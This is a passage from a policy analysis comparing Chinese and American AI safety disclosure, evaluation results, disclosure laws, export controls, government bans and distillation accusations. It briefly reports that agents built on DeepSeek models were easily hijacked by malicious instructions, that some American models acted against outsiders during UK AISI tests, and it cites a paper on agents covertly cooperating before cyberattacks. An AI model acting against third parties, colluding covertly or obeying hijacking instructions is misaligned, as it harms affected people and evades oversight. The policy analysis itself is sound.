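| Share of releases | 10% | 100% |
| Share of flagship models | 100% | 100% |

Both companies tested and disclosed the same amount, but Company A scored a tenth as high as the other because it offered customers more versions.

How much this affects the real count depends on how many releases each model family contains. If the average family had ten members, the 857 releases would form about 86 families. If each of the 31 results then belonged to a different family, 36% of families would have a published result, including about 10% that had one by launch, and nearly two-thirds would have none. These assumptions are generous, since several results may belong to one family.

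Leaving out research models would change the share much less. SemiAnalysis counted 741 models meant for products and 116 for research. Even if none of the research models had a published result, the share would rise only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

Counting variants separately is reasonable because a smaller or specialised version can refuse fewer harmful requests than the flagship, so someone who downloads a version without its own test results lacks information about its safety. The 3.6% figure fairly reflects how often a user can find a safety result for the exact model in use, but it is a poor estimate of what share of major Chinese launches came with safety results.

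SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Reuters noted only that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety documents for some major launches. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to every American release since 2021, including small research models and each size of Google's and Meta's open-weight families. The American share would probably be higher than 3.6%, but it could be far below what readers would guess from the long reports on flagship models.

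SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities in all three of hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding does not depend on variants, since a single flagship model with all three would have disproved it. It is better evidence of a gap between the countries than the 3.6% figure, because the leading American companies do publish such reports. But the standard is demanding, since a company that had published detailed results on hacking alone would not meet it.

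### Late and unpublished tests

Of the 31 results, 22 appeared after the model's launch. DeepSeek's Nature paper on R1, for example, came out about eight months after R1 and nine months after V3, the other model it covered. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) described the company as the first major AI developer to publish peer-reviewed research on its models' safety risks. Peer review takes time and can improve the work, but companies that adopted R1 in its first months had to do so without the results.

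DeepSeek also appears to have run tests it never published. An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that the company had evaluated its models for "frontier risks", the severe dangers that the most advanced models might pose. The article, *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce such findings. One anonymous source is weak evidence of the tests' quality, but the claim supports SemiAnalysis's warning against treating a lack of published results as proof that a company did nothing.

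According to experts cited by Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, Beijing watches closely for threats from AI, so Chinese companies prefer not to publish safety test results that might shake confidence in the market. By contrast, American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money, said Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore.

DeepSeek became more open on 3 December 2026, when it published a summary of its policy on severe risks. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reported that the policy covers cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If DeepSeek plans to release a model as open-weight, it will test the model in all four areas without its online service's filters. This addresses one of the main differences between CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and the company's own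 tests with its risk controls running.

The policy sorts models into three tiers in each risk area:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
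| L3 | At or above the frontier of models that developers offer only through controlled channels | As for L2, plus evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's limit |

The thresholds depend on what other companies have released. This is partly reasonable, because an attacker gains little from a new model that is weaker than one they can already download. But whenever any company releases a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek can put a more capable model in the lowest tier. If every developer used the same rule, the most permissive developer would in effect set the limit for the rest.

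The ethics committee has at least seven members from across the company and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek will record the safety margin for an L3 model internally, so the public may never see the evidence behind the most important decisions. The policy contains no test results, and SemiAnalysis would not have counted it as a disclosure. However, the policy does make specific promises that outsiders can use to judge DeepSeek's next releases.

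### Grades for Chinese and American developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers from both countries on one scale. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The areas contain 37 indicators, from tests of dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The overall score is the average of the six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is zero. The table gives three of the areas:

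| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D |
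| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The three top-ranked companies are American, but Z.ai and Alibaba ranked above xAI, and Mistral ranked last. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem.

Z.ai and Alibaba earned their best grades on current harms, where they beat Meta and came close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That grade relies heavily on benchmarks of model behavior. Both companies failed on risk assessment, where reviewers looked for evidence of dangerous-capability tests and outside checks. Their models therefore compare better with American ones than their safety documentation does, although the current harms grade also covers areas such as privacy and military use.

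All three Chinese companies scored lower on documentation partly because none had published a safety framework, which states the risks a company will test for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. The institute recommended, in identical words, that each company publish a framework, do more than defer to regulators and set up a whistleblowing policy. DeepSeek's December policy partly meets the first recommendation, so the company could reasonably receive a higher grade in the next index.

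A Chinese company could object that some of the criteria reflect Western practices. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary schemes, none of them Chinese: reporting to the G7, the EU's code of practice, commitments made at a summit in Seoul, a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and the institute's own survey. According to Longterm Wiki, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies have signed similar domestic commitments to look for severe threats and be open about their models' abilities and limits. The index has no indicator for these commitments.

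The institute has tried to reduce this problem by giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation in each area. The panel also included Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In the previous edition, from December 2025, reviewers found that China's binding requirements to label AI content and report incidents gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators", according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

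Removing this bias would not close the gap. If the reviewers had given DeepSeek the same B+ as Anthropic for information sharing, DeepSeek's overall score would have risen by about 0.4, to roughly 0.9, still far below OpenAI's 2.28. But the objection also applies to other areas, because a company must publish documents to do well on frameworks, governance and risk assessment. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice.

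The reviewers also criticized leaving safety to the government, calling this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. This is partly a disagreement about who should be responsible. A company in a heavily regulated country may reasonably follow the regulator's plan, while an American company with few legal duties has more need to write its own. The criticism is stronger where the regulator has no plan for a particular danger, and China's national standard sets no specific test for hacking or biological weapons.

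Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more directly. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* draws on documents such as the company's privacy policy, which explains that DeepSeek infers users' approximate location from their internet addresses. This information is useful to customers but doesn't show whether the model will help someone build a weapon. A transparency score, whether high or low, therefore cannot establish whether DeepSeek's models are safe or whether CAISI's findings about them are correct.

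How much a developer publishes about safety can be a poor guide to how its models behave in tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* noted that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Yet no publicly available hijacking attack worked on the model in CAISI's tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more, but their models acted against real outsiders during UK AISI's tests.

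Readers also have to trust much of what companies publish. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that the final version of GPT-5.5 blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks its outside testers had confirmed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that UK AISI had been unable to verify this. Publishing the claim is still better than publishing nothing, because it is specific enough for another tester to prove wrong.

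### Disclosure duties in China, the United States and the EU

Part of the difference in what developers publish comes from the law. Chinese companies make safety filings with the regulator before launching a service, but the public does not see them, so a developer can meet all its legal duties and still count as having disclosed nothing.

Researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba described the filing process as opaque even for developers, according to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China’s Growing AI Oversight* (2025). They also warned that exemptions for open-source AI could create risks if nobody monitors them properly.

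The host of The Cognitive Revolution, interviewing Concordia AI's Brian Tse for the podcast episode *Chinese AI*, described China's testing requirements for consumer products as stronger than any in the United States. A requirement to test does not include a requirement to publish, so China could have stricter testing rules and still reveal less. SemiAnalysis noted, however, that China's binding rules mainly concern applications and their effects on users. They do not require developers to assess or publish the risks that come from a model's abilities.

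| Jurisdiction | Main duty | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| China | Security evaluation and filing before a public service launches | Little beyond the fact of registration |
| California | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and report on new frontier models | The framework and reports, with some deletions allowed |
| European Union | Developers of the most advanced models assess and reduce severe risks | Summaries where needed; full reports go to the regulator |
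| United States, federal | No general duty to publish | Whatever companies choose to release |

The European system resembles China's in that developers disclose more about their safety tests to the regulator than to the public. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, developers send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce severe risks. The main difference from China is that the EU regulator asks about dangerous capabilities.

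New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Leading American companies published safety reports before the state laws applied, so legal duties cannot explain the whole difference between the countries. The laws will make it harder for American companies to stop publishing if it no longer suits them.

In July 2026, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, a federal bill that could go further. According to Hashim, in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the bill would require all the developers it covers to publish transparency reports. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an independent audit every year.

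The US government has been less open about its own criteria. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but decided not to release it. Some secrecy may be necessary to protect the tests, but it leaves American officials in a weak position to criticise Chinese regulators for keeping safety filings private.

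## How test results are used in export controls and restrictions

Most American restrictions on Chinese AI rest on concerns that safety tests do not measure, such as the military value of chips, the storage of data in China and alleged theft of intellectual property. No known American restriction on a Chinese AI company followed directly from a published safety evaluation. Test results appear mainly in reports by legislators and think tanks that call for further restrictions. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on AI, also on security grounds, and the draft's thresholds do not depend on a test of danger either.

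### Chip controls since 2022

The original US chip controls predate both the models that Chinese laboratories built after ChatGPT and the tests of those models. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two rules to limit China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment. BIS said these items could help China modernize its military, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). OpenAI launched ChatGPT the following month, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes, and Chinese laboratories then scrambled to build their own models.

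A year later BIS extended the rules to less capable chips, more kinds of equipment and more countries, saying it wanted to close loopholes. In January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled chip exports worldwide. It would also have controlled the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models to keep them from malicious actors, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reported that the administration kept the older controls on chips for China.

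Those controls left a gap. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop this:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
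- Exports of certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for some American companies.
- The AI Diffusion Rule formally ends.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave 19 November as the date the rule was expected to take effect. BIS maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that a company selling computing power as a service was not exporting anything, which is hard to reconcile with that position. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

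The chip rules set limits by computing power, so a Chinese company whose models passed every safety test would face the same limits as one whose models failed. Jailbreak scores also have no bearing on whether the fear of military use is justified.

### The 2025 House report on DeepSeek

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of an investigation into DeepSeek. It made four accusations:

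- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that Washington has designated as a Chinese military company.
- It covertly alters its answers to match party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
- It very probably used unlawful distillation to build its model.
- It appears to use Nvidia chips, including tens of thousands that the United States does not allow companies to export to China.

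Of the committee's four charges, only the one about propaganda can be checked by testing a model's answers, and later tests by CAISI and by Pan and Xu broadly support it. None of the four concerns jailbreaks, hijacking or help with weapons. The committee could not have cited CAISI's results on DeepSeek, which were published months later. In its charge about chips, the committee also treats DeepSeek's success as a sign that chips were getting past the export controls, which is an argument for better enforcement whether or not the model is safe.

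At a House hearing on DeepSeek that he chaired on 8 April 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte said that Americans needed to understand the models' capabilities and vulnerabilities "in order to encourage the adoption of American models" over Chinese ones (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, in *Transcript*). Chinese officials could cite this remark as strong evidence that American testing has a commercial motive. However, Obernolte was speaking for himself and not for CAISI, and he also described American leadership in AI as a national security requirement. A year later he introduced the Frontier Act, which would impose audits on American developers.

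### Government bans on DeepSeek

The first federal bans on DeepSeek came within days of R1's release on 20 January 2025. The Agriculture Department blocked it on 28 January and the Transportation Department on 30 January, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. Both acted before Cisco published its jailbreak test on 31 January. The Agriculture Department also blocked other public AI sites, using risk levels that Microsoft supplied with its security software, so its decision was not aimed only at a Chinese product.

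The Commerce Department told its staff in March 2025 not to use DeepSeek's apps or websites. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices* attributes the ban to concern that the company could obtain sensitive information. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that Commerce had an unpublished test of R1 by then. If so, the results could have influenced the decision. But the concern about data was enough to explain the ban, and governments with less at stake in the AI race shared it. Australia, Italy and Taiwan had already banned DeepSeek from government devices. South Korea's intelligence agency complained that the service collected users' typing patterns, which could identify them.

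On 19 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order for federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products. Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. A council of federal agencies that reviews risks in government purchasing had recommended the order. The main grounds were that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the government has broad legal access to it, and that prompts from federal employees could reveal sensitive information.

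DHS did use technical evidence. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reported that DHS cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app and warned that the models "may contain malware". Testing an app measures the quality of the company's software, not whether the model resists misuse, and the malware warning describes a possibility rather than a finding. None of these accounts of the order mentions CAISI's results.

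It is odd that DHS reportedly did not use CAISI's test results, because they support part of its ban better than the evidence it reportedly did use. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. Some of these may run the downloaded weights on American computers, so prompts need not reach China and the argument about data storage would not apply. CAISI's finding that attackers could easily hijack agents running on DeepSeek's models would still apply, at least to the 2025 versions.

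CyberScoop notes that some of the concerns about privacy and data collection could also apply to American models. The concern about Chinese law is specific to Chinese models. A department that wanted only to protect its data might have restricted all outside AI services, with a stricter rule for Chinese ones, which is roughly what the Agriculture Department did. The DHS order also came amid wider measures against Chinese technology, including bans on new models of drones and routers (The Straits Times, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*), which AI tests cannot explain.

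### CNAS's proposal for assessments within 72 hours

In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report that a Chinese magazine's editors later attacked, Remler (2026) argued that the government should use tests much more. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after CAISI finished it. Remler complained that no diplomatic promotion or policy action followed. If the government had ordered the tests to justify sanctions, it would presumably have made more use of the results.

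Remler also wrote that Washington had taken no action against a Chinese AI developer since 2024. But on 8 June, four days before CNAS published the report, the Department of War added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The same update added the carmakers BYD and NIO and several solar manufacturers, so the department was not selecting companies by how their chatbots behaved.

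Under Remler's proposal, the Commerce Department would publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major release by any of seven Chinese developers. Each assessment would cover at least hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. Other agencies would receive any classified parts within 96 hours. Congress would give CAISI $10–20 million a year for the work, which would at least double the centre's reported budget.

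Faster assessments would be less accurate. The joint test of Kimi K3, published a week after the model's launch and before its weights were out, covered only some of the institutes' cyber tests. Remler argues that even a preliminary result is better than letting American companies adopt a model that nobody independent has examined. This is reasonable if the assessment is clearly marked as preliminary and CAISI corrects it later, but people tend to keep citing early figures. In *Red Lines*, for example, Remler wrote in June 2026 that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely" to follow malicious instructions, without mentioning in that sentence that CAISI had measured this on a model from May 2025. He also described CAISI's cost comparison as being with R1, but CAISI had used DeepSeek's best model.

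The proposal applies only to Chinese models, with American ones as a comparison. Remler, an American advocate of tougher policy, defends this by claiming that existing testing is biased in China's favor. He argues that Western testers' fixation on American models has exaggerated the risks of technology built under the rule of law and given China "a free pass". He pointed out that Britain's AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications, though this was no longer true a month later. Beijing also considers Western testing biased, but against China.

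Remler wants tests to lead to restrictions. He wrote that the threats already demand tougher measures, such as tighter export controls and limits on investment, but that officials cannot calibrate these well without more analysis. Under this approach, test results would affect how severe the restrictions are and which companies they apply to, but not whether there should be any.

### The House committees' report of November 2026

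In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee began a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They gave concern about distillation as one of the reasons for it, in House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Their report followed on 20 November. Its five findings are mostly about markets and industrial policy:

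| Finding | Could a safety evaluation test it? |
|---|---|
| American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track | No |
| Price, flexibility and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and America lacks a competitive alternative | Only the claim about performance |
| Much Chinese progress rests on capabilities taken from American models | No |
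| China releases open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent | No |
| Risks are rising with capability, and ordinary evaluations may miss some of them | Partly |

In the foreword, the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee used test results to argue that Chinese models are dangerously capable. They cited an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) could build complete software exploits on its own. The developer rated it on par with Anthropic's Mythos Preview from five months earlier. The committees also wrote that NIST had identified "Zhipu's model" as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They concluded that nobody could still assume China was six months behind in cybersecurity.

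An American developer competes with Z.ai, but it also has reason not to overstate a rival's abilities, and others can check its claim using the downloadable weights. The committees' reference to NIST is harder to assess. CAISI's July assessment covered GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 outscored that model at hacking within days. The committees were either relying on a later finding about a newer Zhipu model or repeating an outdated finding.

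An attacker reportedly broke into South Korean banks in September and October using a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If the reports are accurate, the break-ins are stronger evidence of danger than any test on a simulated network, although criminals have misused American models as well.

In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), Uren, who writes on cybersecurity for Lawfare, was most sceptical of the report's finding about risk. He called it "a bit handwavy", because risks that are hard to detect could exist in any AI system, wherever its developer is based. The companies' own precautions reassured him. DoorDash, for instance, told the committees that it treats everything that goes into or comes out of a model as untrusted. Uren thought the greater danger was that companies may stop buying American models, which can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese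 ones.

The committees' 12 recommendations would ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Because the proposed ban is based on country of origin, it would treat GLM-5.2, which withstood every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, the same as the DeepSeek models that failed badly. A rule based on test results would distinguish between them, but it would not address the committees' fear of dependence.

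The threat of restrictions is already affecting companies. Cursor, the coding platform owned by SpaceX, had built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, which compete with the Chinese models.

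### The distillation charges

The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported that Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use, so the charge depends on evidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated. Anthropic holds the account records.

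The White House took up the issue in April, and on 22 July Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Kratsios said the company had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, which switched quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used similar ones in Thailand. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that companies that stole intellectual property could be sanctioned or placed on the Entity List, which would bar American firms from supplying them without a licence.

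Kratsios released no technical evidence, but a screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's outputs. Those outputs could have come from the many conversations with Claude published online, and they could have come from an older model rather than Fable. Some industry experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source, since it and K3 came out so close together.

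The joint advisory of 8 September names six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions, MeriTalk reported. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the agencies listed which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. American developers can compare these details with their own records, but independent researchers would need some of those records to confirm who was behind the accounts.

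Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges would total 3.4 billion tokens if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. Nous Research needed only about 53 million tokens to change a Qwen model's political answers. Billions of well-chosen tokens could plausibly teach a model a great deal about coding or using tools, but they are a small part of what a developer needs to train a large model from scratch. Moonshot could therefore have distilled Claude, as alleged, even if distillation doesn't explain most of what K3 can do.

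None of this establishes whether K3 is safe. Distillation concerns how a developer made a model, and two models that behave identically pose the same danger to users even if only one developer broke a competitor's terms. Kratsios connected the issues in April, arguing that distillation can strip away the guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A copied model may well acquire skills without the original's refusals, but testers can measure refusals without knowing where the model's training data came from. Z.ai is among the accused companies, yet its GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking comparatively well in CAISI's tests, so distillation does not inevitably produce weak safeguards.

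Washington may also be unable to stop distillation attacks. When the government announced its plan in the spring, Uren welcomed the "fist-shaking" in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) but did not expect it to frighten Chinese laboratories.

### Whether a larger American lead makes AI safer

Dario Amodei of Anthropic offers a safety argument for export controls that does not depend on Chinese models being badly made. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that democracies should slow AI development enough to manage its risks, but by no more than their lead, or Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", and supporters of this view favour tighter export controls and measures against distillation.

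Tests that estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones can be used to calculate how long American developers could slow down out of caution before losing their lead. Suppose the United States leads by *L* months and both countries have been advancing at the same speed. If American developers slow to a fraction *s* of that speed and Chinese developers do not, the lead lasts *L* / (1 − *s*) months. With an eight-month lead, which is CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, American developers could work at half speed for 16 months. With a four-month lead, they could do so for eight months.

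The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed. If they depend on distilling American models, as the joint advisory alleges, an American slowdown would slow them too. If they fell to three-quarters of their former speed, the eight-month lead would last 32 months. On the day of the advisory, Bessent said of Chinese developers that "they can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, AP reported. If he is right, there is much less reason to fear being overtaken than Amodei supposes. Anthropic competes with the companies that such controls would hold back, though that does not affect the logic.

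Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, replied in the newsletter ChinaTalk that nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. Several people in Washington told her that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none had a clear answer when she asked how big it had to be. She wrote that evaluations have shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the past year, yet people still describe China as catching up or about to win. She concluded that policy depends more on a sense of threat than on benchmark results, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

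Qian attributes the sense of threat to Chinese advantages that matter less than people think:

- **Talent:** Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
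- **Data:** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

Her account fits some of the record. Kimi K3's low hacking scores in July did not prevent the November chip rule or the House committees' call for a wider ban. But the committees did cite new test results, and if a Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview within five months, those results gave them some reason for alarm. Remler would add that rankings are the wrong measure, because a model that can attack a hospital's network is dangerous even if an American model can do it better. This is a good objection to treating the Chinese lag as reassuring, but it applies equally to American models and does not support Amodei's view that a larger lead improves safety.

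One commercial argument against controls is that many American companies want Chinese models. According to Uren, 60% of the American tokens sent in August 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) quoted Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, as saying that excellent open-source models "should be used". An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that AI leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem and not on one frontier model. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommended recalibrating export controls and supporting American open models.

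Controls may also have led Chinese companies to build more efficient models. Stanford researchers found that these companies prioritise models that need little computing power, and The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* presents this as a response to the chip embargo. Efficiency can help a company cope with a shortage of computing power without ending it, so it does not show that the controls have failed. The Insider reported that Moonshot had to stop accepting new users days after launching K3 because it was short of computing power.

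### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Companies had to begin registering such exports immediately, before the draft became law, a requirement that ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes as unprecedented for the list.

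China's Commerce Ministry said its draft AI export curbs were meant to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". It cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Four days later, China's Foreign Ministry responded to the American ban on DeepSeek by opposing "the over-generalization of national security", TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reported. The measures differ because China was restricting its own exports, while DHS was refusing a foreign product. But if citing security without publishing a test suggests a pretext, Beijing's draft is open to the same suspicion.

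The closest American equivalent is the AI Diffusion Rule:

| | AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | China's draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | At least 10²⁶ training operations | 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten |
| Open models | Weight controls covered only closed models | Public technology exempt; simpler licensing for open-source exports |
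| Stated aim | Keep advanced models from malicious actors | Prevent misuse and keep AI under human control |

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) is the source for the Chinese thresholds. Press accounts differ on whether the thresholds apply to all models or only to those trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could harm national security.

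Parameter count is a poor measure of a model's danger. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would cross the Chinese threshold, although the American and British institutes found it far behind at hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5 is much smaller, at 744 billion, and a later model from the same company alarmed the House committees. The top-ten criterion might still cover such a model, but it is a strange way to prevent misuse. The Straits Times reports that the rankings include safety as well as performance and usage, so a model could face restrictions partly because it was unusually safe. The criterion makes more sense if Beijing also wants to keep its best technology in China.

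The draft also covers solar technology, which supports the same conclusion because solar has nothing to do with keeping AI under human control. China added algorithms to the list in 2020, after Washington had told TikTok to sell its American business or face a ban, according to The Straits Times. ChinaTalk writes that in recent years the list has mostly named technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. Both Beijing and Washington can be motivated by security and leverage at the same time.

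The US government has also restricted American companies' models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but later lifted the restriction, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

### Chinese developers' reduction of cyber capabilities

In November 2026, the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson found that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. In August, Z.ai had instead carried out security reviews and warned organizations about vulnerabilities before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

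Most of these changes followed the draft export controls, so the companies may have been trying to avoid trouble with Beijing. They also had evidence of misuse. CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organizations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Whatever their motives, leading Chinese companies are now acting on a danger that American and British testers have also warned about, which makes it difficult to dismiss those warnings as invented.

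Removing hacking material from training helps protect open-weight models because users cannot restore a missing skill simply by switching off refusals. Users might still retrain the model to hack, and Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that no method eliminates the risk completely. Removing the material also explains how Kimi K3.1 could refuse nothing on safety grounds in Artificial Analysis's tests even though its developer was taking precautions.

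These changes will complicate future comparisons because CAISI's chart of hacking ability does not distinguish developers that cannot build a model skilled at hacking from those that choose not to. If Chinese models' scores fall in 2027, American officials could present the drop as a widening US technological lead, even if safety measures caused part of it.

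## How results are read across borders, and attempts at shared testing

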